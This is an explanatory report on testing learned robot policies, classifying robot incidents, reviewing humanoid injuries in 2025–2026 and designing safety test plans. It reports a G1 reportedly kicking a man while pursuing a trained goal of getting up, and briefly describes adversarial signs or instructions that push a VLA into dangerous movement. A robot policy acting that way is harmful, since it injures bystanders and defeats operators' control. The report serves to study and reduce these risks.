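# Testing robot policies and responding to robot incidents: current practice, its gaps, and the comparison with software security

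## What a robot policy is and who answers for it

A robot policy is the program that maps a robot's sensor readings, and the instructions people give it, to movements. For most of the history of robotics, engineers wrote that program by hand as a list of positions or a set of rules. Many newer robots instead run on a learned policy, which is a neural network. A neural network is a very large mathematical function, and a computer adjusts its internal numbers (its weights) until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Testing a policy means running it on tasks and recording when it succeeds, fails or does something dangerous. Incident response begins when a robot in service hurts somebody, breaks something or moves in a way nobody permitted. People must then stop the robot, find the cause, fix it and decide whom to tell. Factories have tested programmed machines and responded to incidents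 with them for decades, but much of what they learned depends on being able to read the program.

### From camera image to joint command

A leading design for learned policies is the vision-language-action model, or VLA. *FoveaVLA* (2026) describes the common recipe: developers take a network that already handles images and text, add a component that outputs actions, and train the result to imitate demonstrations on robots. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) writes such a policy as a probability distribution,

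$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad A_t = [a_t, \dots, a_{t+H-1}], \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t],$$

where $I_t$ stands for the camera images at moment $t$, $\ell_t$ for the instruction ("put the blue crate on the belt") and $q_t$ for the measured state of the robot's own joints. The output $A_t$ is an action chunk, a run of $H$ future actions. A low-level controller carries the chunk out, as *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) explains. It can also execute only the first few actions, after which the policy computes a new chunk from fresh images.

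Predicting actions in chunks reduces drift. A robot that makes a small error ends up in a position that the demonstrations cover less well, where it makes larger errors. Making fewer separate predictions gives these errors fewer chances to compound. But chunks also put people nearby at risk, because the robot reacts more slowly. If it carries out 25 actions, at 50 a second, before computing the next chunk, it moves for half a second based on an old image. A hand moving at one metre a second covers half a metre in that time. A separate safety layer can stop the arm sooner, but the policy can't respond to the hand until it computes the next chunk.

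A humanoid runs several such programs in layers. In Helix 02, the system on the American company Figure's humanoids, the slowest layer interprets language and decides the order of the steps in a task. A middle layer turns camera, touch and joint readings into whole-body movement 200 times a second, and the fastest layer drives the joints 1,000 times a second. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes the fastest layer as a network of 10 million parameters that learned from more than 1,000 hours of human motion data, entirely in simulation. The network replaced over 109,000 lines of code, according to eWeek's *Figure Launches Humanoid Robot Upgrade Helix 02 for Full-Body Autonomy*.

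*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) dates robots that replay fixed motions without sensory feedback to the 1950s through the 1970s, and robots that react through if-then rules to the following three decades. With a fixed-motion robot, such as a welding arm in a car plant, an engineer can print the program, list every position in it, run it slowly with nobody near, measure how far the arm reaches and put a fence beyond that distance. If opening the gate cuts the power, a passer-by's safety depends on the fence and the switch and hardly at all on the program. A humanoid that walks among people has no fence, and its policy contains no list of motions to read.

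### Why a learned policy is hard to test

A robot may move differently when it runs the same policy twice from the same start. As the formula above shows, the policy is a distribution, and the robot executes one draw from it. Many current models use diffusion or flow matching, which start with random numbers and refine them in steps into a smooth motion, so different numbers can produce a different motion. A developer can fix those numbers for a test to make the software repeatable, but the physical setup can still vary. For example, a crate may sit two millimetres further left. One successful run therefore shows that the policy can succeed, but is weak evidence of how often to expect success.

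Behaviour also changes with details of the scene that a person would barely notice. In *We know how to build smarter robots*, Kolhar (2026) gives a different floor texture and an object at an unfamiliar angle as examples of what troubles a robot trained on tidy demonstrations. Kolhar is a test engineer at Figure but was writing in his own name, and he gives no failure rates. Developers try to counter the problem with domain randomization. They randomly vary conditions such as friction, weight and lighting during simulated training, so that real conditions fall within the range seen in training. Figure reports using it across more than 200,000 parallel simulated environments. The technique widens the range of conditions a policy can handle, but only for the kinds of variation developers thought to include. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) still lists the gap between simulation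 and reality among the sources of accidental harm.

Kolhar ranks robots by how they learn. He considers testing fairly tractable for robots that only imitate demonstrations, and thinks that listing test cases stops working for those at the top of his scale, which learn by trial and error. This ranking seems to underestimate how hard it is to test vision-language-action models. They learn largely by imitation, but a policy that accepts any sentence as an instruction and any room as a scene can encounter more situations than a test engineer can list.

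Software updates are harder to review when the policy is a neural network. When an engineer changes one function in hand-written code, colleagues can read the difference and judge what else it might affect. Figure's *Helix* describes a model that uses one set of weights for all its behaviours. Training it further on parcels changes weights that it also uses to handle cups, and nobody can tell from reading the new weights how its handling of cups has changed. If the company then sends the new weights to its whole fleet (all the robots that run the same policy or software), every robot changes on the same day. This is a difference of degree, because ordinary updates also break seemingly unrelated parts of a program, but the programmer can start looking for the fault in a list of changed lines. Developers can freeze parts of a network during training, which limits the change but does not make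 it easier to read.

### One dropped crate and five parties

Suppose a humanoid robot moves crates from a shelf to a conveyor belt in a warehouse. It opens its hand too early and drops a crate on the foot of a delivery driver who has come in for a signature. This example is invented, but companies are pursuing similar work. Figure's *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics* describes adapting its model to package handling.

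The developer of the model has the training data, the weights of every earlier version and the results of past tests. If its engineers also had the camera images and joint readings from that afternoon, they could run the policy on them again and see how often it commands the hand to open. They can get those recordings only if the robot stored them and the warehouse agrees to send them. They also cannot tell from their office that somebody swapped the fingertip rubber last week.

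The robot's maker knows the motor currents, the temperatures, the wear on the hand, and whether the same type of hand has failed at other sites. That is enough to tell whether a cable snapped or the robot was following a command. But if another company trained the network that issued the command, the maker cannot explain why the network issued it. Figure designs its own models, so one company has both the hardware data and the knowledge of how the model was trained. By contrast, a developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download may not know that the robot exists.

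The integrator, the firm that installed the robot, chose the shelf, the route and the speed limits, and recorded where it expected people to walk. It can check whether a driver was supposed to be in that aisle. But it probably left the site months ago, and unless someone tells it about updates, it doesn't know whether the robot still runs the policy it watched during installation. Some buyers don't hire an integrator. Kolhar reports that a humanoid now costs as little as $14,000, and a small business that sets one up itself is its own integrator, whether or not it realizes this.

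The operator, here the warehouse company, has access to the witnesses, the security video and the shift leader who noticed the robot fumbling on Tuesday. It has to decide within minutes whether to switch off the other robots. To do that, it would need to know whether the early release was a one-off or something the policy will repeat on the next crate. The operator needs this answer more urgently than the other parties but is the least able to find it.

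The driver has a broken toe. He does not know which company trained the policy, which version was running or who has the recording, and he never consented to work beside the robot.

It is unsettled who pays when a robot causes harm. Perlo and colleagues argue that highly autonomous machines need new rules on accountability and liability, and the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's own association, asks for clearly defined liability frameworks in *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026*. Part of the difficulty is that an error in one component can cause an error in the next. Yang and colleagues describe a robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. The perception software misread the situation, the planning software then pulled the car over when it should have stayed where it was, and the taxi operator paid a settlement of several million dollars. In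 the warehouse, the equivalent stages may belong to different companies, each holding part of the record. Contracts can divide the cost among those companies, but the driver is not a party to them.

### How many robots, and where

Conventional machines still make up nearly all of the world's robots. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* puts the stock of industrial robots at five million in 2025, with more than 600,000 installed that year. IFR's *New World Robotics Data by International Federation of Robotics reveal* (2026) reports that companies bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics.

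Counts of humanoids are smaller and disagree, probably because they include different kinds of robot. The IFR counted about 7,000 for 2025, excluding consumer and military models, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, from the market research firm Counterpoint Research, gives more than twice that for the same year. Numbers have grown steeply since. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives over 22,000 for the first half of 2026, while WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) cites a count of about 19,100 from another firm, Smart Analytics Global. Counterpoint's third-quarter figures, reported in the Chinese outlet IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破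 1.6 万台* (2026), add another 16,000 and bring its nine-month total above 38,000.

Sources disagree about what the robots do, which matters more here than how many there are. Counterpoint assigns over 60% of first-half shipments to entertainment, research and the production of training data, 19% to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing and logistics. On those figures, factories and warehouses together would have received about 4,000 machines. IDC (2026), another research firm, likewise places more than 85% of deployments in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Smart Analytics Global, however, classes over 70% of shipments as industrial and commercial. Most of that share may be commercial, a category that could include robots hired out to dance. The IFR's secretary general describes carmakers running pilots with single-digit or sometimes double-digit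 numbers of humanoids per plant, which fits the lower estimates of factory and warehouse use better.

Humanoids are still uncommon in warehouses, and a bystander near one in 2026 is more likely to be a visitor than a delivery driver. Counterpoint attributes most of the third quarter's growth to parks, shops and other public places. AgiBot, the largest maker, expects to have about 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year. It had built 20,000 humanoids by September, by its own count in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Shipment totals include robots that replay a rehearsed dance or stand in a laboratory, so the number that move among people under a learned policy must be smaller. None of these sources counts those robots separately.

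### Incident, near miss, behavioural failure, vulnerability

Four terms describe what can go wrong. An incident is an event in which a robot injured someone, damaged property or left its permitted behaviour. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. A behavioural failure is harmful or wrong behaviour that a policy can produce without an attacker. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a system do what its owner does not allow. The first two terms describe events and the last two describe causes, so more than one can apply to the same case.

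If a robot drops a cup and the cup breaks, the property damage makes it an incident, though a trivial one. It is also a behavioural failure if the policy commanded the hand to open, but not if a cable in the finger snapped, in which case retraining the network would not help. If the policy drops the cup and it lands undamaged, the policy has failed at its task but has not necessarily left its permitted behaviour. It works better to read "permitted behaviour" as the limits people set on where a robot may go, how fast, with how much force and with what in its hands, because counting every fumbled grasp as an incident would make the serious ones hard to find. A fumble inside those limits is a failed task, while the same fumble with boiling water beside a child is a near miss.

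A robot that swings its arm through an empty space where a worker often stands has had a near miss. It is also an incident if the arm broke a limit set by the integrator. The robot's own log can still show a success, because the contact sensors register nothing and the crate may well reach the belt. Only people on the site know that a worker often stands there. A hypothetical example shows why near misses should be recorded. Suppose 100 robots each complete 1,000 work cycles a day, the stray swing occurs once in 100,000 cycles, and someone is standing in the space a fifth of the time, regardless of what the robot is doing. The fleet then averages one stray swing a day and hits someone about every five days. If the operator records only the blows, the developer learns of only a fifth of the stray swings.

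If an outsider takes over a warehouse humanoid by radio, the weakness in the radio link is a vulnerability, and it was one before anybody used it. A researcher who demonstrates the weakness on her own robot has found a vulnerability without causing an incident, and software security has long-standing customs for what she should do next. Once the outsider steers the humanoid, it has left its permitted behaviour, and that is an incident even if he only makes it wave. The incident need not involve a behavioural failure, since the policy may have been working perfectly until he bypassed it.

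Vulnerabilities and behavioural failures are harder to tell apart when an attack works through the policy. Perlo and colleagues describe attacks in which somebody arranges a visual scene, or words an instruction, so that a VLA produces a dangerous movement. Suppose a printed sign can do this. A prankster who holds it up is exploiting a vulnerability, but if a supplier's poster happens to carry the same words, the same movement is a behavioural failure. The flaw in the network is identical in both cases, and a company that sends one report to its security team and the other to its testing team could take a long time to notice this.

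## The case for counting weak practice among the largest risks from robots

The argument for ranking weak testing and slow incident handling among the largest risks from robots starts from the premise that every policy has faults, because it will meet situations its developers never listed. How many of those faults reach the public depends on testing. A developer will see a fault that occurs once in ten runs within a morning, but 1,000 hours of tests have only about a 1% chance of revealing one that occurs once in 100,000 operating hours, so the developer will probably release the policy without knowing about it.

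All the robots in a fleet then share the fault. If 5,000 robots have the same weights, they will tend to make the same mistake in the same scene, whereas one forklift driver misjudging a corner doesn't cause drivers in other cities to misjudge theirs. One correction also fixes every robot, so how often the fault repeats depends on the speed of the response, which is the last premise.

Together the premises give a formula for the expected number of harmful events before correction:

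$$E = r \times N \times h \times (d_{\text{detect}} + d_{\text{contain}})$$

Here $r$ is the number of harmful events per operating hour, $N$ is the number of robots and $h$ is the hours each one runs per day. The detection time $d_{\text{detect}}$ lasts until somebody who can act on the fault recognizes it, and $d_{\text{contain}}$ lasts from then until the company has paused the fleet, restricted it or replaced the policy so that no robot can repeat the fault.

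Suppose a fault causes one harmful event per 100,000 robot-hours in a fleet of 5,000 robots that each run 10 hours a day. The fleet runs 50,000 robot-hours a day, so it averages 0.5 events a day. The company can expect 1 event if it corrects the fault in 2 days, compared with 30 if the correction takes 60 days. Testing lowers $r$, and a faster response lowers the number of days. Harm is proportional to both, so halving either one halves the harm.

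The two-day case is harder to achieve than it looks. At 0.5 events a day the first event takes two days to arrive on average, so a company that learns of faults only when they hurt someone has no time left to act. Detection also depends on whether anyone tells the developer. If the developer hears of each event with probability $p$, and one report is enough to recognize the fault, then on average $1/p$ events happen before it knows:

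$$E = \frac{1}{p} + r \times N \times h \times d_{\text{contain}}$$

If only one injury in ten is reported, ten people on average are hurt before the developer learns of the fault, however large the fleet is. A larger fleet just reaches that number sooner. Reports of near misses can reveal the fault before it hurts anyone.

Both formulas treat $r$ as constant, which understates the risk. If shops across a country put up the same decorations in the same week and the policy misreads them, the events will happen close together.

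### Who was in control when robots hurt people

Press reports describe humanoids hurting at least six people between November 2025 and June 2026. Whether better policy testing would have helped depends on what was moving the robot, which could be a learned policy, a remote operator or a scripted routine. The reports often omit this, and the three can overlap. For example, an operator may start a recorded kick while a learned controller keeps the robot balanced.

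The clearest failure of a learned policy happened in July 2025 at REK, a company that stages robot fights. An H1, a 1.8-metre, 47-kilogram humanoid from the Chinese maker Unitree, was hanging from a crane when it began to thrash and brought the crane down, though nobody was hurt. REK's Cix Liv said the team had run a full-body policy while the robot's feet weren't touching the ground (Ngo, 2025, *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*). Presumably the policy had learned to balance on a floor, and in the air its corrections achieved nothing, so it kept making more of them. Researchers call such a difference between training conditions and conditions of use a distribution shift. Nobody has independently verified the video of the incident, and some viewers suspected a publicity stunt. *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing*,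 an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, lists damaged equipment and technicians who narrowly escaped injury.

Another H1 had thrashed during a test in China that May. OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025) attributes this to badly tuned balancing algorithms but does not specify whether a neural network had learned them. It also reports that only a complete power cut stopped the robot.

A learned policy may also have caused an injury in February 2026. Futurism (2026) describes a man who grabbed a G1, Unitree's smaller humanoid, to stop it from tipping over, and ended up with a bleeding nose after it kicked him. Eren Chen, who claims to work for the rival maker Booster Robotics, blamed reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error to collect a reward. He said training had taught the robot to do whatever it takes to stand up after a fall. Chen is an outsider commenting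 on a video, but if he is right, the kick was a behavioural failure, and anyone who leans over a fallen G1 running the same policy is at risk.

The worst of the six injuries involved a remotely operated robot. On 12 November 2025, a robot at a science museum in Xiangyang, in Hubei province, kicked a five-year-old girl in the face during a kindergarten visit. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches. According to City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her* (2026), her family said a staff member was steering the robot with a remote, and a museum official admitted that the operator had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot incorrectly. OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) attributes the injury to the robot's "autonomous or semi-autonomous behavior". The OECD labels that text as AI-generated, and the museum's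 account is the better evidence. A count of learned-policy failures based on the database would therefore wrongly include this incident.

A person was also in control in December 2025, when a G1 kicked the engineer whose movements it was copying in real time. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) collects news reports of the incident. One attributes the kick to a delay in the copying, and another to an error in measuring distance.

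Nobody has published enough to establish why a robot left its preset path in Chengdu before a spectator was hurt. The Chinese magazine 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026) reports that a humanoid about 1.6 metres tall was performing in a shopping mall on 3 February 2026 when it suddenly left the path, moved towards the crowd and knocked over an elderly person, who suffered soft-tissue bruising. Witnesses in The Asia Business Daily's *Falling and Colliding* described the spectator colliding with the robot while trying to get out of its way. The preset path suggests a scripted routine, but a slip, a navigation error or someone using a remote control could have made the robot leave it. The maker's name never became public.

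The cause of the kick in Xinjiang is just as unclear. On 1 June 2026, a humanoid doing martial-arts moves at an amusement park in Urumqi hit a boy in the abdomen with a roundhouse kick. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* (2026) says the robot was probably a G1 and lists remote-operation systems among those that may have played a part, but does not determine the cause. Gadget Review's *Robot Kicks Child In Stomach During Demo In China* (2026) calls the routine pre-scripted. That may well be right, but something or somebody still has to start a scripted kick. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026) reports that the boy escaped serious injury and that his mother complained that staff reacted slowly.

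Several robots failed around two robotics events in Beijing in August 2026. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026) describes robots that lost control, hit barriers, thrashed or broke at the waist during preparations, damaging only property. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot Snaps In Half After Full-Speed Crash At 'Robot Olympics' Training* (2026) reports that a sprinter, whose model it doesn't name, failed to brake in a training run and ran into a cushioned wall. Mullick's *Humanoid robot crashes after Beijing sprint* (2026) describes an H1 that veered off course and crashed. At the games themselves, a weightlifting robot fell headfirst into the judges' table, according to EssentiallySports' *Wild Scenes as Robot Taken Out of Competition by Stretcher* (2026).

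None of these reports establishes what controlled the robots that failed. Global Times' *Can humanoid robots move beyond the games?* (2026) reports that more teams had moved from remote control to full autonomy this year, and EssentiallySports quotes an engineer who attributes one runner's odd arm position to reinforcement learning. So learned policies controlled some of the 2,056 robots there, but possibly not the ones that crashed.

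中国新闻周刊 also found that no physical barrier separated the robot from the audience in Xiangyang, Chengdu or Urumqi, where spectators were injured. A rope a few metres back would probably have prevented all three injuries, regardless of who or what was controlling the robot. The lack of a barrier counts as weak practice, but on the venue's part, and policy testing would not have corrected it. The manager of another amusement park told the magazine that anyone who can afford a robot can enter the business, and that operators don't know what would count as compliance because the industry has no common standard.

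The Xiangyang case also shows how long detection can take. The girl's injury reached the press more than nine months after it happened. The newspaper 羊城晚报's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (2026) reports that the museum formally opened its humanoid exhibit one month after the kick. Whether anyone had told Unitree is not public. Unless a law required the venue to report the injury, another museum with the same robot would have had no warning.

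### Deaths and injuries from industrial robots

Industrial robots have a longer record, which includes deaths. *Robotics in the Workplace*, from NIOSH, the American institute for research on workplace safety, gives 41 robot-related deaths in the United States between 1992 and 2017. NIOSH had earlier counted 61 for 1992 to 2015, according to Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*. The shorter period has the higher count, so the difference must come from the method, and the official number of deaths is uncertain. The difference may come partly from how investigators find cases. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* describes a team in Washington state that searches injury records for keywords, and notes that a standard classification for robot injuries would help.

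*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 robot accidents in the severe-injury reports that American employers filed with the federal safety regulator from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots accounted for 54 of them, with 66 injuries, mostly amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots accounted for the other 23, with 27 injuries, mostly broken legs and feet. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 accidents that injured operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, or 27 to 49 a year, compared with about 10 a year in the American data. The American reports cover only severe injuries, so the difference does not show that Korean robots are more dangerous.

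*Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, The Machine Record's retelling of the regulator's file, describes one such accident, from March 2018. A 63-year-old employee went into a robot cell to adjust a sensor, then asked the operator to restart the machines and watched two full cycles to check the repair. The employee stepped into one robot's space during the third cycle and was killed when the arm came down. Nothing in the file suggests that the robot departed from its program. More testing of the program would not have prevented the death, but an interlock that keeps the arm still while somebody is inside the cell might have.

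None of these counts separates robots running learned policies from programmed robots, and almost every robot was programmed for most of the years they cover. The counts show that robots doing what their programmers intended can kill, even in workplaces with decades of experience, but we can't use them to estimate how much more or less dangerous a learned policy is. Perlo and colleagues cite several reports of industrial injuries rising after companies introduced AI-controlled robots. That would be more direct evidence, but injuries could also rise because the people next to the robots have to work faster.

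### What a short list of injuries can prove

Nobody has published the robots' operating hours, so their injury rate is unknown. Sceptics can fairly say that six reported injuries, most of them minor, are very few for machines that makers now ship by the tens of thousands. But judging the risk requires the number of injuries per hour of operation, and particularly per hour near people, because a robot in an empty laboratory can't injure anyone.

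Suppose the press reports ten injuries in a year in which 15,000 humanoids are in use. The fleet runs for a total of 1.5 million hours if each robot is used for 100 hours a year at shows and demonstrations, or 30 million if each works full shifts for 2,000 hours. The ten reported injuries may be all that occurred or only a tenth of them. The last column below applies each resulting injury rate to the earlier fleet of 5,000 robots running 10 hours a day.

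| Hours per robot per year | Share of injuries reported | Injury rate | The fleet of 5,000 would injure someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | one in ten | 1 per 15,000 hours | about three times a day |
| 100 | all | 1 per 150,000 hours | every 3 days |
| 2,000 | one in ten | 1 per 300,000 hours | every 6 days |
| 2,000 | all | 1 per 3 million hours | every 60 days |

The same ten reports are consistent with incident rates that differ by a factor of 200, depending on how many hours the robots spent near the public. At the highest rate, no company could responsibly keep its robots running, while at the lowest they might be safer than the people they replace. Since most humanoids so far have gone into entertainment, research and data collection, the true number of hours is probably closer to the low figure, but that is a guess. Not knowing the hours weakens the alarming reading as much as the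 reassuring one, because a viral video of a robot kicking a child doesn't show how many shows ended without a kick.

### What force limits and stops can contain

A robot with a bad policy isn't necessarily dangerous, because engineers can put a separate layer between the policy and the motors that caps speed and force and stops the robot when somebody comes too close, whatever the policy commands. The rate $r$ is then the rate of dangerous commands multiplied by the share that gets through. If the example's policy issues one dangerous command per 100,000 hours and the safety layer catches 99 out of 100, the fleet produces an average of one harmful event per 10 million hours. A 60-day delay would then lead to an expected 0.3 harmful events instead of 30. On these numbers, the safety layer prevents more harmful events than cutting the response time from 60 days to 2.

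This objection is close to decisive for a slow arm bolted to a table, because the arm can stop and hold still. It is weaker for a humanoid, which needs considerable force to stay upright. A force cap low enough to make every kick harmless might leave it unable to walk. If somebody cuts the power, a 47-kilogram robot can fall on whoever is standing beside it. Cutting the power was a safer option for the thrashing H1s, which were hanging from cranes, than it would be in a crowd. Force limits also don't help when the danger comes from what the robot is holding, as with the crate over the delivery driver's foot. A low cap would also rule out the hard kicks that audiences came to see at the martial-arts shows.

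A stop also has to work when somebody needs it. Gadget Review describes a G1 in Shaanxi province that struck a boy in the face during a dance in March 2026 and kept dancing after its handlers intervened. The account gives few details, but if it is accurate, either the handlers had no effective stop or they didn't know how to use it. In the United States, a former safety engineer at Figure alleges in a lawsuit that the company's robots can move with dangerous force. A company has to measure how much its safety layer catches on the actual robot, running the actual policy. This objection is therefore a good reason to test the stop before refining the policy, but a much weaker reason to worry less about testing overall.

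### Comparing practice with the other risks

Perlo and colleagues sort the risks from robots into physical, informational, economic and social categories, without ranking them. Better testing and faster incident response would reduce some of these risks considerably and others not at all.

| Risk | What better testing and response would change |
|---|---|
| Accidental harm | Fewer faults at release and fewer repeats of those that remain |
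| Malicious use | Harder for outsiders to take over a robot or talk it past its safety rules; no effect on an owner who wants to hurt somebody |
| Surveillance | Fewer leaks of recordings; no effect on recording that a company or government intends |
| Bias | Some reduction, if testers look for it |
| Loss of jobs | None, and possibly a faster loss |
| Concentration of power | None |

Job losses complicate the case for ranking weak practice first, because better testing could increase them. Perlo and colleagues point out that the economic risks may arise because robots work "too well". An employer who doesn't trust a robot keeps the worker, so testing that makes robots more dependable also makes it easier to replace people. Better incident response can also concentrate power. The quickest way to contain a fault is through a channel that lets one company change or halt every robot it has sold,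 which gives whoever controls that channel control of the whole fleet.

The ranking also has a logical problem, because it lists weak testing beside accidents and successful attacks, which weak testing helps cause. The claim makes sense only if it is about how much of the expected harm from robots would disappear if companies tested and responded well and everything else stayed the same. Good practice would probably prevent a large part of the harm from accidental injury, provided that "practice" includes barriers, trained operators and working stops as well as tests of the policy. It would prevent some of the harm from takeovers by outsiders and roughly none of the harm from unemployment.

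Perlo and colleagues give evidence both for and against this reducible part being large. The gaps they consider most significant in existing policy include certification for different kinds of robot, reliable benchmarks and monitoring after deployment, all of which are matters of practice. But they also find that physical risks already have some of the most robust rules, while hardly any law deals with economic risks, so a government able to hire one more official could reasonably assign that person to work on robots' effects on jobs.

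Schneier on Security's *Robots Are Already Killing People* (2023) also concludes that physical harm should come first, but for a different reason. It argues that robots have been killing people for decades, while the dangers of a superintelligent program remain theoretical. One of its examples is a robotic anti-aircraft cannon that fired dozens of rounds in under a second and killed nine South African soldiers in 2007, possibly because of a software failure. Such deaths are a good reason to act on physical harm now, but they don't establish that it is the larger risk, because a danger that arrives later could be greater. The cannon example also shows a limit of the formula above, which counts events but ignores their severity. A response that took days would not have helped the soldiers, and only testing and containment before release can help with failures of that kind.

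On present evidence, weak practice is plausibly the largest cause of physical harm from robots that makers and operators could remove by themselves. Nothing in the record supports ranking it above job loss or concentrated power, whose harms are measured in different units and mostly lie in the future. The strongest reason to count it among the largest risks is that expected harm will grow in proportion to the fleet unless the fault rate or the response time falls. At the example's fault rate and with a 60-day response, a single fault in a fleet of 500,000 robots would cause 3,000 harmful events.

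## Choosing what to test

Even a long series of tests will miss a fault that none of them can trigger. Researchers who compare robot policies usually choose a set of tasks, such as folding a towel, opening an oven or putting a bowl on a coaster, and count how often the robot finishes them. A safety test plan starts with the ways the robot could hurt somebody, then sets out the runs that would show whether it does.

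### From a kitchen to a list of hazards

The plan begins with the operating domain, meaning the places, tasks, people and conditions for which the maker declares the robot fit. For example, the maker of a hypothetical home robot that unloads a dishwasher might declare it fit for private kitchens with a level floor, for crockery, cutlery and pans of up to two kilograms, and for households with children. Leaving children out would save a good deal of testing, but the robot's safety would then depend on parents following the manual and keeping toddlers out of the kitchen. Tests should include violations of any limit that people will predictably break.

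Next the team lists what could go wrong within that domain.

| Hazard | How it could happen at the dishwasher | What the tester measures |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful contact | The arm swings towards the cupboard as somebody leans in for a cup | Closest distance, speed, and force on contact |
| Fall | The robot steps in a puddle under the open door | Where it lands and how much warning people get |
| Dropped or hot object | A wet glass slips, or a pan comes out straight after the hot cycle | Drop height, surface temperature, who is underneath |
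| Wrong instruction followed | The owner says to leave the knives, and the robot starts with them | Which object the hand goes to first |
| Right instruction, dangerous setting | The owner says to put the glasses away while a toddler sits below the cupboard | Whether the robot waits, asks or carries on |
| Failed sensor | Steam fogs the camera | Time from the fault to a safe state |
| Lost network | The connection drops while the robot holds a knife | What the arm and hand do in the next few seconds |

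Five conditions make many of these hazards worse: poor lighting, clutter, children, objects the robot has never handled, and long shifts, during which motors heat up and lenses gather grease. Crossing the seven hazards with the five conditions gives 35 combinations, and for each one the team writes down either a test or a reason for not having one. Clutter on the counter probably matters little when the network drops. Poor lighting may matter more, though the connection is easy to miss, because a robot without a network falls back on a smaller on-board model, which may perform worse in the dark than the one in the data centre.

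The share of boxes with a test in them is a poor measure of coverage, because some situations are much more common or more dangerous than others. If situation $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$ and the team gives its possible harm a weight $s_i$, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_{i\ \text{tested}} p_i s_i}{\sum_{i\ \text{listed}} p_i s_i}.$$

Suppose nobody is within reach of the robot for 98% of its working time, and the team weights a mistake near a person 100 times as heavily as one in an empty kitchen. Tests in an empty kitchen then cover 98% of the robot's working time but only 33% of the weighted total ($0.98 / (0.98 + 2)$). The weights are judgements, and two sensible teams could choose very different ones. The formula also overstates any plan's coverage, because a situation that nobody thought of is missing from the denominator as well as the numerator.

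### Sixteen runs instead of 1,024

Hazards often need several conditions at once, so the team has to combine them. Suppose it picks five factors with four levels each.

| Factor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | Daylight | Ceiling lamp | Low sun in the camera | Nearly dark |
| People | Nobody | Adult at the counter | Adult reaching into the rack | Toddler |
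| Object in the hand | Plate | Wine glass | Chef's knife | Unfamiliar utensil |
| Surroundings | Clear | Crowded counter | Wet floor | Cupboard door open at head height |
| State of the robot | Just started | Six hours into a shift | Smeared lens | No network |

There are $4^5 = 1{,}024$ combinations. At 20 repeats of each, with ten minutes to run the robot and reset the kitchen, they would take about 3,400 hours. (How many repeats a claim needs is a separate calculation.)

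Testing all pairs of levels takes far fewer runs than testing every combination. The team chooses runs so that every level of each factor appears with every level of each other factor at least once. Five factors form 10 pairs of factors, and each of these has $4 \times 4 = 16$ pairs of levels, which makes 160 pairs of levels to cover. Each run covers 10 of them, one for each pair of factors, so the team needs at least 16 runs. Here 16 are enough, and they take about 53 hours with the same number of repeats.

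The grid below sets what the robot holds for each combination of lighting and people, with each item appearing once in every row and column.

| | Nobody | Adult at the counter | Adult reaching in | Toddler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Daylight** | Plate | Glass | Knife | Utensil |
| **Ceiling lamp** | Glass | Plate | Utensil | Knife |
| **Low sun** | Knife | Utensil | Plate | Glass |
| **Nearly dark** | Utensil | Knife | Glass | Plate |

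Every object appears once in each row, so it is tested in every kind of lighting, and once in each column, so it is tested with every kind of company. Two more grids of the same sort add the surroundings and the state of the robot. Mathematicians have long known three 4-by-4 grids that fit together so that all the remaining pairs also occur exactly once. When the numbers of factors and levels are less convenient, a computer can search for a short list of tests, which may repeat some pairs.

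Suppose the policy loses track of small people when the sun shines into its camera, and this matters only when the robot is carrying a blade. The plan above includes a knife in low sun with nobody there, a knife near a toddler under the ceiling lamp, and a toddler in low sun while the robot holds a wine glass. It never combines all three conditions, so the robot passes. The 16 runs contain 160 of the 640 possible triples, so an arbitrary plan of this kind has a 75% chance of missing a fault that needs one particular triple. Covering every triple takes 64 runs, which is still only a sixteenth of the full set.

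The plan also treats all pairs as equally important, although a toddler beside a knife deserves more attention than a plate under a lamp. Testers can fix this by going through the hazard table and adding the worst combinations by hand. Timing is harder to cover. A test in which a toddler is in the kitchen from the start differs from one in which the toddler runs in after the robot has picked up the knife, and the plan can include the second test only if the toddler's arrival time is one of its factors.

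### A run can succeed and still be dangerous

If a tester records only task success, a robot that carries a knife from rack to drawer succeeds even if it passes four centimetres from its owner's hand, while a robot that detects the hand and stops, leaving the knife where it was, fails.

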